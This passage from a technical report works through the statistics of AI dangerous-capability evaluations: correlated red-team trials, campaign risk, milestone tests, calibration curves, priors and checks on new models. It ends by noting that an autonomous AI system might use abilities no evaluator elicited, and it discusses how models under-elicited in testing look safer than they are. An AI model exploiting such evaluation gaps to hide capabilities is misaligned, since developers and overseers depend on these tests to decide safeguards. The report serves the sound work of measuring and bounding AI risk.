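The calculations so far treat trials as independent. Repeated attempts at the same scenario usually aren't, because whatever stopped the first attempt tends to stop the others. Suppose there are *m* trials per scenario, and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their total is the sum of *m* separate variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* times as large as one variance. It is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent trials. Dividing by this factor gives the effective number of trials:

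*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Forty trials in eight scenarios of five, with *r* = 0.5, are equivalent to 40/3, or about 13, independent trials. If all forty fail, the upper limit on the risk is about 20 percent, compared with 7 percent for 40 independent trials. The 20 percent limit is an approximation because it comes from putting the effective number of trials into the binomial formula. A more careful model gives each scenario its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution that produces the same correlation, and yields a limit of 16 percent.

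Evaluators can't estimate the correlation *r* from a clean record, because its outcomes don't vary. They have to take it from tests in which some trials succeeded. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that take several steps and often require tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require combining several documents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for programming problems, with a median of 0.74. Averaged over the 16 models in that study, about 80 percent of the problems had the same result in all five runs.

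With a correlation of 0.30, the forty trials would count as 18 independent trials, and with 0.95 they would count as 8. The lowest correlation comes from the hardest GAIA questions, where the agent succeeded 6.6 percent of the time. Of these cases, that may be the closest to a red-team test in which success is rare, but it covers only one agent on 26 questions.

Further attempts at the same scenarios soon stop helping, because the trials in one scenario are never worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, however many there are. With *r* = 0.5, eight scenarios can't be worth more than 16 independent trials, even with a thousand attempts at each. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) likewise found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Evaluators who use a language model to decide whether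 trials succeeded would therefore gain little by asking it ten times about each trial.

Mustahsan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both find that, for a fixed number of runs, more tasks with fewer repeats give a more precise average. Forty scenarios with one trial each could count as 40 trials, provided the scenarios are independent. But Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating problems becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per problem are best when a new one costs as much as 73 to 88 runs. Building a simulated company network may well cost that much compared with a single attempt to break into it. Running eight scenarios five times each can then be a sensible design, as long as evaluators don't report the result as 40 independent trials.

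The choice of unit can make a record look stronger than it is. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* also counts its components separately under each test condition, which gives 54 cases without a false positive and lowers the limit from 13.9 to 5.4 percent. It treats the lower figure as descriptive and bases its verdict on the 20 components.

### From one attempt to a campaign

Attackers can try more than once. Suppose a campaign consists of *B* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, and the developer wants at most a 1 percent chance that any of them succeeds. The largest acceptable *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ᴮ = 0.99. To exclude anything higher at 95 percent confidence, the evaluator needs enough clean trials that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

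*n* / *B* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Each attempt in the campaign thus requires 298 clean trials, or almost 60,000 for the criminal group with 200 attempts in the earlier example.

Trials of a whole attack also leave the later steps untested when the model fails early. This happened in April 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and did not complete the attack, so the result did not necessarily show weakness against operational technology. In May, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Even ten failures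 by the older version would have ruled out only success rates above 26 percent, and only for that version.

Testing the steps separately avoids the problem of early failure and could greatly reduce the upper limit on the risk. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues introduced a method that divides a task into ordered *milestones* and starts the agent from a prepared state for each one. The estimated chance of completing the whole task in one run is the product of the chances of passing each milestone. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone.

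*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record implies for a campaign. If every milestone has the same chance of success *p*, all forty attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025, for 97.5 percent confidence, gives *p* = 8.8 percent. If the chances differ but make the record just as likely, their product is smaller, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006 percent. Forty failures at the whole task would give a limit of 8.8 percent, nearly 1,500 times as high.

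The risk over a campaign depends on how far each failure sets the attacker back. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, completing the task takes four successes in a row. In 169 attempts, such a run can end at any of 166 points, from the 4th attempt to the 169th. Multiplying 166 by 0.006 percent gives a completion risk of just under 1 percent. A computer-assisted proof raises the number of attempts to 185.

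If the attacker keeps all progress, four successes anywhere in the campaign are enough to complete the task. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. At 8.8 percent per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11, so the record is enough to certify only 10 attempts. With 169 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly complete the task.

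The next table shows how many attempts Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify at a completion risk of at most 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence unless otherwise stated.

| Clean record | Every failure resets progress | Attacker keeps progress |
|---|---|---|
| Four milestones, ten failures each | 169 | 10 |
| The same, at 95 percent confidence | 371 | 12 |
| Four milestones, twenty failures each | 2,427 | 19 |
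| Three milestones, ten failures each | 8 | 4 |
| Six milestones, ten failures each | 222,455 | 31 |

The evaluator chooses how many milestones to use. If failures reset progress, going from four to six adds only twenty failures to the record but multiplies the certified number of attempts by about 1,300. The larger number is justified only if an attacker has to pass all six milestones in order.

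Assuming that an attacker must start over after a failed step is also optimistic for many attacks. A stolen password may still work after the next step fails, and a person running an AI agent can often save its state and restart from there. Detection might force the attacker to start over, but without evidence that it would, it is safer to use the figures that assume the attacker keeps earlier progress.

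### What milestone tests leave untested

Both sets of figures depend on the transport assumption that the chance of passing a milestone in a real campaign never exceeds the chance of passing it from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the milestone test does not check this assumption.

It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose an attacker's approach gets the agent through every step in 8.8 percent of campaigns and through none in the rest. Separate tests of each step, each with a fresh choice of approach, would succeed 8.8 percent of the time, which is compatible with the forty failures. But a campaign would have an 8.8 percent chance of completing all four steps in four attempts, not 0.006 percent. Testing the steps separately would therefore have no advantage over forty trials of the complete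 task.

The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, chosen because each step depended on the one before. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and collected 100 samples at each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5 percent interval for one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, it fell outside for seven, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

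Agents had reached the right answer by routes that the milestones left out. Højmark and colleagues expect the resulting underestimate to grow in more complex tasks, which have more possible routes. More trials at each milestone would not correct it, only narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low. A developer relying on that estimate could decide against safeguards that are needed.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method when the agent can't pass a milestone. An expert reads through several possible next actions, ordered by the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first that seems to make progress. Picking the action at rank *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/[*i*(*i* + 1)]. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more severely. The factor is 1/2 even when the expert accepts the model's first choice, so an agent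 that needed no correction in ten steps would get an estimate of 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent.

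## Calibrating with effort recorded, and testing the map on new models

Milestone tests can make a system look safer than it is, and so can a score obtained with little effort. If the evaluator recorded the effort, the calibration curve can account for it. The twelve-system table lists the token budget behind each score, so we can refit the curve with score and budget as separate inputs.

### One curve for each budget

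With both score and effort as inputs, the evaluator has to decide which pairs of systems the fit must keep in order. A reasonable rule is that the fit must give system A at least as high a risk as system B if A scored at least as high with no more effort. If A scored higher but took more effort, the rule leaves the pair unordered, because the extra points may come from the extra effort. This kind of rule, called a *partial order*, orders 39 of the 66 pairs among the twelve systems, whereas ordinary isotonic regression orders all 66.

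The least-squares fit under a partial order still has an explicit formula, which *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs* (2018) states in terms of upper and lower sets. An upper set *U* contains, along with each member, every system that must be at least as risky. A lower set *D* contains, along with each member, every system that must be at most as risky. The fitted value for system *k* is then

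*m*ₖ = max over *U* containing *k* of [ min over *D* containing *k* of the average outcome of the systems in both *U* and *D* ]

With only two budgets, the evaluator can take a shortcut by running PAV separately on the five low-budget and seven high-budget systems, then checking the pairs that the rule orders across budgets. Eight pairs need checking, such as system 8 (57, high budget) and system 9 (63, low budget). None is in the wrong order after the separate fits, so no further pooling is necessary.

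| Score | Budget | Outcome | Fit ignoring effort | Fit with effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | L | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | L | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | H | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 31 | L | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 38 | H | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 44 | H | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 52 | L | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 57 | H | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 63 | L | 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 70 | H | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 78 | H | 0 | 67% | 50% |
| 85 | H | 1 | 100% | 100% |

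A new system that scored 55 would get an estimated risk of 100 percent with a low budget and 0 percent with a high one. The curve that ignores effort gives 50 percent in both cases. Under the 5 percent rule, the developer would now release six systems without safeguards instead of three.

The squared error falls from 1.83 under the full order to 0.5 under the partial order. This drop is no evidence that effort matters, because the partial order imposes fewer restrictions, so its error on the fitting data can never be larger.

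### What the second input costs

Splitting the data leaves very few trials for each estimate. The three low-budget systems that scored 31 or more all succeeded, but that is compatible with a risk as low as 37 percent. The four high-budget systems that scored 57 or less all failed, which is compatible with a risk as high as 53 percent. Neither group alone rules out a common risk of 45 percent.

Two groups can differ even when their limits overlap. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used for the main outcome of their laboratory trial, compares the groups directly. Three successes can fall among seven systems in 35 ways, and only one puts all three in the low-budget group. The probability of that happening by chance is 1/35, or about 3 percent.

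That would be fairly strong evidence if the two groups had been chosen before the trials. But PAV set the boundaries afterwards, so the low-budget group starts where the successes begin and the high-budget group stops just before they do. Comparing all the systems at each budget avoids this problem, and gives success rates of 3/5 at the low budget and 2/7 at the high one. A difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance 31 percent of the time. This comparison is probably too cautious, because it ignores that the low-budget systems scored 22 points lower on average. Even so, the twelve trials cannot establish that the two curves differ, let alone by how much.

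Recording more levels of effort makes risk harder to estimate. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (2017) traces the difficulty to large sets of points in which no two are ordered, since the order then doesn't help estimate any of them. If evaluators had spent more effort on every higher-scoring system, the rule would order no pairs, and the fit would copy the twelve outcomes. When both inputs take many values, the worst-case mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−1/2). Halving the typical error, which is the square root of that, then takes 16 times as many trials, compared with eight times for a single score, where the typical error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/3).

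The fit is also little help with a budget that nobody has used before. A system that scored 55 on a medium budget must be at least as risky as the high-budget systems below it, which have a fitted risk of 0, and at most as risky as system 9, which has a fitted risk of 100 percent, so the fit allows any probability.

### Giving every system the same effort

Evaluators can avoid the second input by testing all systems under one high-effort protocol. In the invented data, they would have to rerun the benchmark for the five low-budget systems but could keep the red-team results, because all twelve trials already followed one protocol. The rule would then order all 66 pairs again, and all the trials would contribute to a single curve. This is probably the best use of a small budget, because benchmark runs are cheaper than red-team trials.

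The protocol has to cover the tested model's refusals as well as tokens. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that developers call test versions of their models "low-refusal" or "without guardrails" without defining these terms. Some of Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues propose that the version used for capability tests should comply with every request it is able to fulfil. Shah and colleagues likewise want evaluators to test models whose safeguards do not suppress their capabilities.

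A fixed protocol also goes out of date. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With better software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluators who adopted the new software only for later models would recreate the problem of uneven effort. To avoid this, they have to retest the old systems whenever they change the protocol, which is impossible for a model that is no longer available.

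McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score as a function of the token budget instead of as a single number. Evaluators can get much of this curve from one set of runs at the largest budget by counting the successes that came within each smaller budget. They can then look up each system's score at the budget that fits a particular attacker. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may level off because of a limit on time or turns, even though the model could have scored higher.

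Isotonic regression still requires the systems to be ordered. One option is to rank one system above another only if its score is at least as high at every budget. If an older system does better on a low budget and a newer one on a high budget, as in the earlier example, their curves cross and this rule leaves them unordered. Reporting the curves shows where this happens, but the evaluator still has to choose an attacker before ranking the two systems.

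Evaluators can also estimate part of the curve without running every trial. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) does this for the number of attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *θ*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *θ*)ᵏ. Five failures in five attempts suggest that *θ* is 0, which would mean the model could never succeed, however often it tried. Tironi and colleagues instead estimate how *θ* varies across all the tasks and average the formula over that distribution.

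The tests covered 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. When the method predicted performance over 60 attempts from five, its average error was between 1 and 7 percentage points, depending on the data set, compared with 13 to 15 points for the simple calculation. But on a benchmark of 30 tasks, the 95 percent intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. The method also assumes that repeated attempts at a task are independent once *θ* is fixed.

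### What a prior contributes

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before the trials, and update it with the results. For a single success rate, the usual choice is a beta distribution. If the prior has mean *m* and counts as much as two trials, the estimate after *s* successes in *n* trials is

(2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*)

With *m* set to the overall success rate of 5/12, the estimate is 77 percent for the three low-budget successes and 14 percent for the four high-budget failures. These are more believable than the raw rates of 100 and 0 percent, but the prior accounts for 40 percent of the weight in the first estimate and a third in the second.

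The choice of *m* can also decide whether a developer adds safeguards. After three failures in three trials, the estimate is 2*m*/5, which is below the 5 percent cut-off only if *m* is below 12.5 percent. Two developers with the same three results could therefore make opposite decisions because they started from different beliefs.

A prior is easier to defend if it comes from similar cases. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used public evaluation results to choose a weak beta prior, then updated it with at most 31 outcomes from a new benchmark. In a competition, their predictions had 24.6 percent less error than a constant forecast of 50 percent. There is no comparable public collection of red-team trials for dangerous capabilities.

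Hierarchical models estimate several related rates together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes their use in AI evaluations as *partial pooling*, a compromise between combining all the data and analysing each group alone. For the twelve systems, combining all the data gives the curve that ignores effort, while analysing each budget alone gives the two separate curves. A hierarchical model's estimates would fall between these, depending on how much the budgets seem to differ. With only two budgets, there is very little evidence of how much they differ, so the prior would largely determine the estimates.

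Partial pooling reversed the direction of the estimated effect in the laboratory trial. Participants with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as those without it, but the hierarchical model of Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The model shares information across tasks, and the AI group did better on most of them. Its estimate may well be better than one based on nine successful people, but it is above 1 because of the other tasks and the assumption that they are related.

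Such a model cannot replace a missing comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which examines leaderboards that combine different models with different supporting software, notes that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for comparisons with little data behind them but cannot link groups that no data connect. In the invented data, no system has a score at both budgets. Testing even a few systems at both would show directly how many points the larger budget adds.

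A prior can also require the whole curve to rise. *Convergence Rates for Bayesian Estimation and Testing in Monotone Regression* (2020) explains an easily missed drawback of such a prior. Some curves, including flat ones, lie at the edge of the set of rising curves, and a prior on that set puts relatively little weight near the edge.

The effect is large with twelve systems. Suppose the prior treats every rising sequence of twelve risks as equally likely. Before any trial, the expected risk is 8 percent for the lowest-scoring system and 92 percent for the highest. If all twelve trials then fail, the estimates fall to 4 and 75 percent. Isotonic regression would estimate a risk of 0 for every system. The steep rise in the Bayesian estimates comes entirely from the prior, since the twelve outcomes are identical.

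One way around this is to fit a curve without the restriction, then replace each curve drawn from the posterior (the updated distribution) with the nearest rising one. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) compares this approach with building the rise into the model, for trials that seek the highest acceptable dose of a drug. It cautions that a safety statement from either method holds under that method's posterior and is not guaranteed for every possible true curve, as a valid confidence limit would be.

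### Causal Judge Evaluation

The closest working precedent for calibrating scores and then checking the curve on new systems is *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which addresses a less dangerous problem. Developers often use a cheap AI judge to grade other models' answers in place of the more expensive assessment they care about. The paper used isotonic regression to estimate the expensive scores from the cheap ones.

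The experiment collected answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous language models. The answers came from five configurations. Four were ordinary: a Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, and a larger model. The fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels, so the experiment measures how well one AI can predict another's grades, not human judgement.

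AI judges tend to favour long answers, much as benchmark scores favour systems with large budgets. Landesberg and Narayan added response length as a second input, using a smooth curve to combine score and length into one index, then running isotonic regression on the index. Adding length increased the share of configuration pairs in the right order from 91.8 to 94.4 percent, but also slightly increased the average error of the estimates. A risk map could use effort in place of length. Unlike the partial order, an index ranks every pair of systems, but fitting it requires estimating from the data how many points a given amount of effort is worth.

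With labels for 5 percent of the prompts, the method put 99 percent of pairs in the right order at one-fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. But 5 percent of the 4,961 prompts is about 250 labels, twenty times the number of trials in the invented data. Each label also belonged to a separate answer with its own score, so the curve had points at many different scores, whereas a map from capability score to risk gets only one score from each model.

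To check whether the curve still holds for a new configuration, Landesberg and Narayan label some of its answers and calculate each answer's *residual*, the label minus the value the curve predicted. If the curve is right on average, the mean residual should be close to zero. Three of the four new configurations passed. The unhelpful one had a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the curve had greatly overestimated its quality. The researchers had designed that configuration to be bad, and the test used labels for 25 percent of the prompts instead of 5 percent. A subtler case appeared in a separate coding experiment, where a model that judged its own answers had a mean residual of −0.065.

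The unhelpful configuration would have ranked last with or without a correction, so a wrong level did not harm the ranking. But a developer who compares a risk with a 5 percent cut-off needs the level to be right.

In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on data in which 30 percent of the cases were positive and applied the curve to data in which about 51 percent were. The estimates were 14 percentage points too low. A map based on older AI systems, few of which were dangerous, could likewise underestimate the risk of newer ones. If a new system's scores lie outside the labeled range, as they would for a frontier model that outscores all its predecessors, Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting only rankings and bounds.

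*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used a similar calibration with human labels. Three AI judges graded diagnoses by ten models for patients at a South African hospital. The researchers then fitted isotonic curves to scores from expert panels, 300 for AI diagnoses and 30 for diagnoses from the ward. Before calibration, the AI judges were about one point stricter than the experts on a five-point scale. Calibration removed this difference on average.

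Calibration also narrowed the gap between the best average score (an AI model's) and the worst (the ward's own diagnoses) from 29 to 13 percent. Very low scores nearly disappeared. On the raw scale, between 10 and 18 percent of each model's cases fell below 2, but at most 2 percent fell below 2.5 on the calibrated scale. The two cut-offs are not equivalent, and Bassett and colleagues regard the second as stricter. But averaging also contributes to the drop, because each calibrated value is the mean expert score for a block of cases. A developer looking for rare, severe failures could miss them in calibrated scores.

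### How many trials does the check need?

The residual test works in the same way for a risk map. The red team runs new trials on a new model, subtracts the predicted risk from each outcome, and checks whether the average is close to zero. A positive average means that the model succeeds more often than the map predicted. If *σ*² is the variance of the residuals and *δ* is the shift to detect, the number of trials needed is approximately

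*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. The next table uses a variance of 0.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 28 or 72 percent. The last column assumes five trials in each scenario with a correlation of 0.5 between them, which triples the number of trials needed.

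| Shift to detect | Independent trials | Five trials per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 17 | 52 |
| 20 points | 39 | 118 |
| 10 points | 157 | 471 |
| 5 points | 628 | 1,884 |

A red team could therefore detect an error as large as the one for the unhelpful configuration with about 17 trials. With the same number of trials, it would detect a shift of 10 points only about 15 percent of the time, so passing the test would be weak evidence that no such shift had occurred. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new system. Fifty labels are enough to detect a shift of about 18 points, and 200 are enough to detect one of about 9 points.

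The variance is smaller at the low end of the curve, but the shifts that matter are smaller too. If the map predicts a risk of 5 percent and the true risk is 10 percent, the red team needs about 185 independent trials to detect the difference.

A more basic problem is that after 157 trials on a new model, the red team knows its success rate against that model to within about 7 percentage points and no longer needs the map. Landesberg and Narayan avoid this problem because labels for a few answers help them estimate the quality of thousands of others. For a risk map, the test saves work only if the result also applies to other models, such as later versions of the same one. The red team could instead run one trial on each of many new models and average the residuals, but there are too few new models to detect a small shift that way.

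A failed test is also hard to interpret when the map was fitted to only twelve trials. The new model may differ from the old ones, or the curve may already have been wrong. Landesberg and Narayan note that the mean residual includes both kinds of error, and that the curve's own error disappears only as the number of labels used to fit it grows.

### Is the estimated risk a lower bound?

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody can tell whether better elicitation would have turned a failure into a success. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

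Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They order tests by the level of danger they can reveal and take the highest level that a system demonstrates as the estimate. They assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate *r* per point, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than *x* points is

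exp(−*rx*)

With *r* = 0.1, the average shortfall is 10 points. A system 10 points above a danger threshold would then score above it in only 63 percent of evaluations. Sparse testing at high levels makes the shortfall larger, which is a problem when models are improving quickly.

The probability from a calibration map is also a lower bound under some kinds of error, but not all. It is a lower bound when the red team misses successes because, by the min-max formula, changing a failure to a success can raise fitted values but never lower them. If a better red team had broken system 8, the estimates at 52 and 57 would have risen from 50 to 80 percent, and no estimate would have fallen. Likewise, if the curve is correct but the evaluator underestimates a new system's score, the estimated risk can be too low but not too high.

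Errors in the old scores work in the opposite direction. Suppose better elicitation would have raised system 4's score from 31 to 60. Its success would then move to the right, and the estimates at 38 and 44 would fall from 33 percent to 0. The original curve was too high at those scores because system 4 was more capable than its score indicated. A new system that scored 40 after thorough testing would therefore get too high an estimate. If evaluators underestimated both the old scores and the new one, the direction of the error depends on which they underestimated more.

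Chance can also make the estimate too high. The three low-budget successes give a fitted risk of 100 percent, but the true risk could be 37 percent. So the map's probability is not a lower bound, even if every score and outcome used to produce it is a lower bound.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to their rule when the risk is misuse by people. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out dangerous capabilities, their failure to do so is evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators can gain this advantage by fine-tuning a model or using a version without safeguards. But they lose it if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or if somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations are very unlikely to meet this standard. For an AI system acting on its own, they see no comparable limit on effort,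 because the system might use abilities that no evaluator had elicited.
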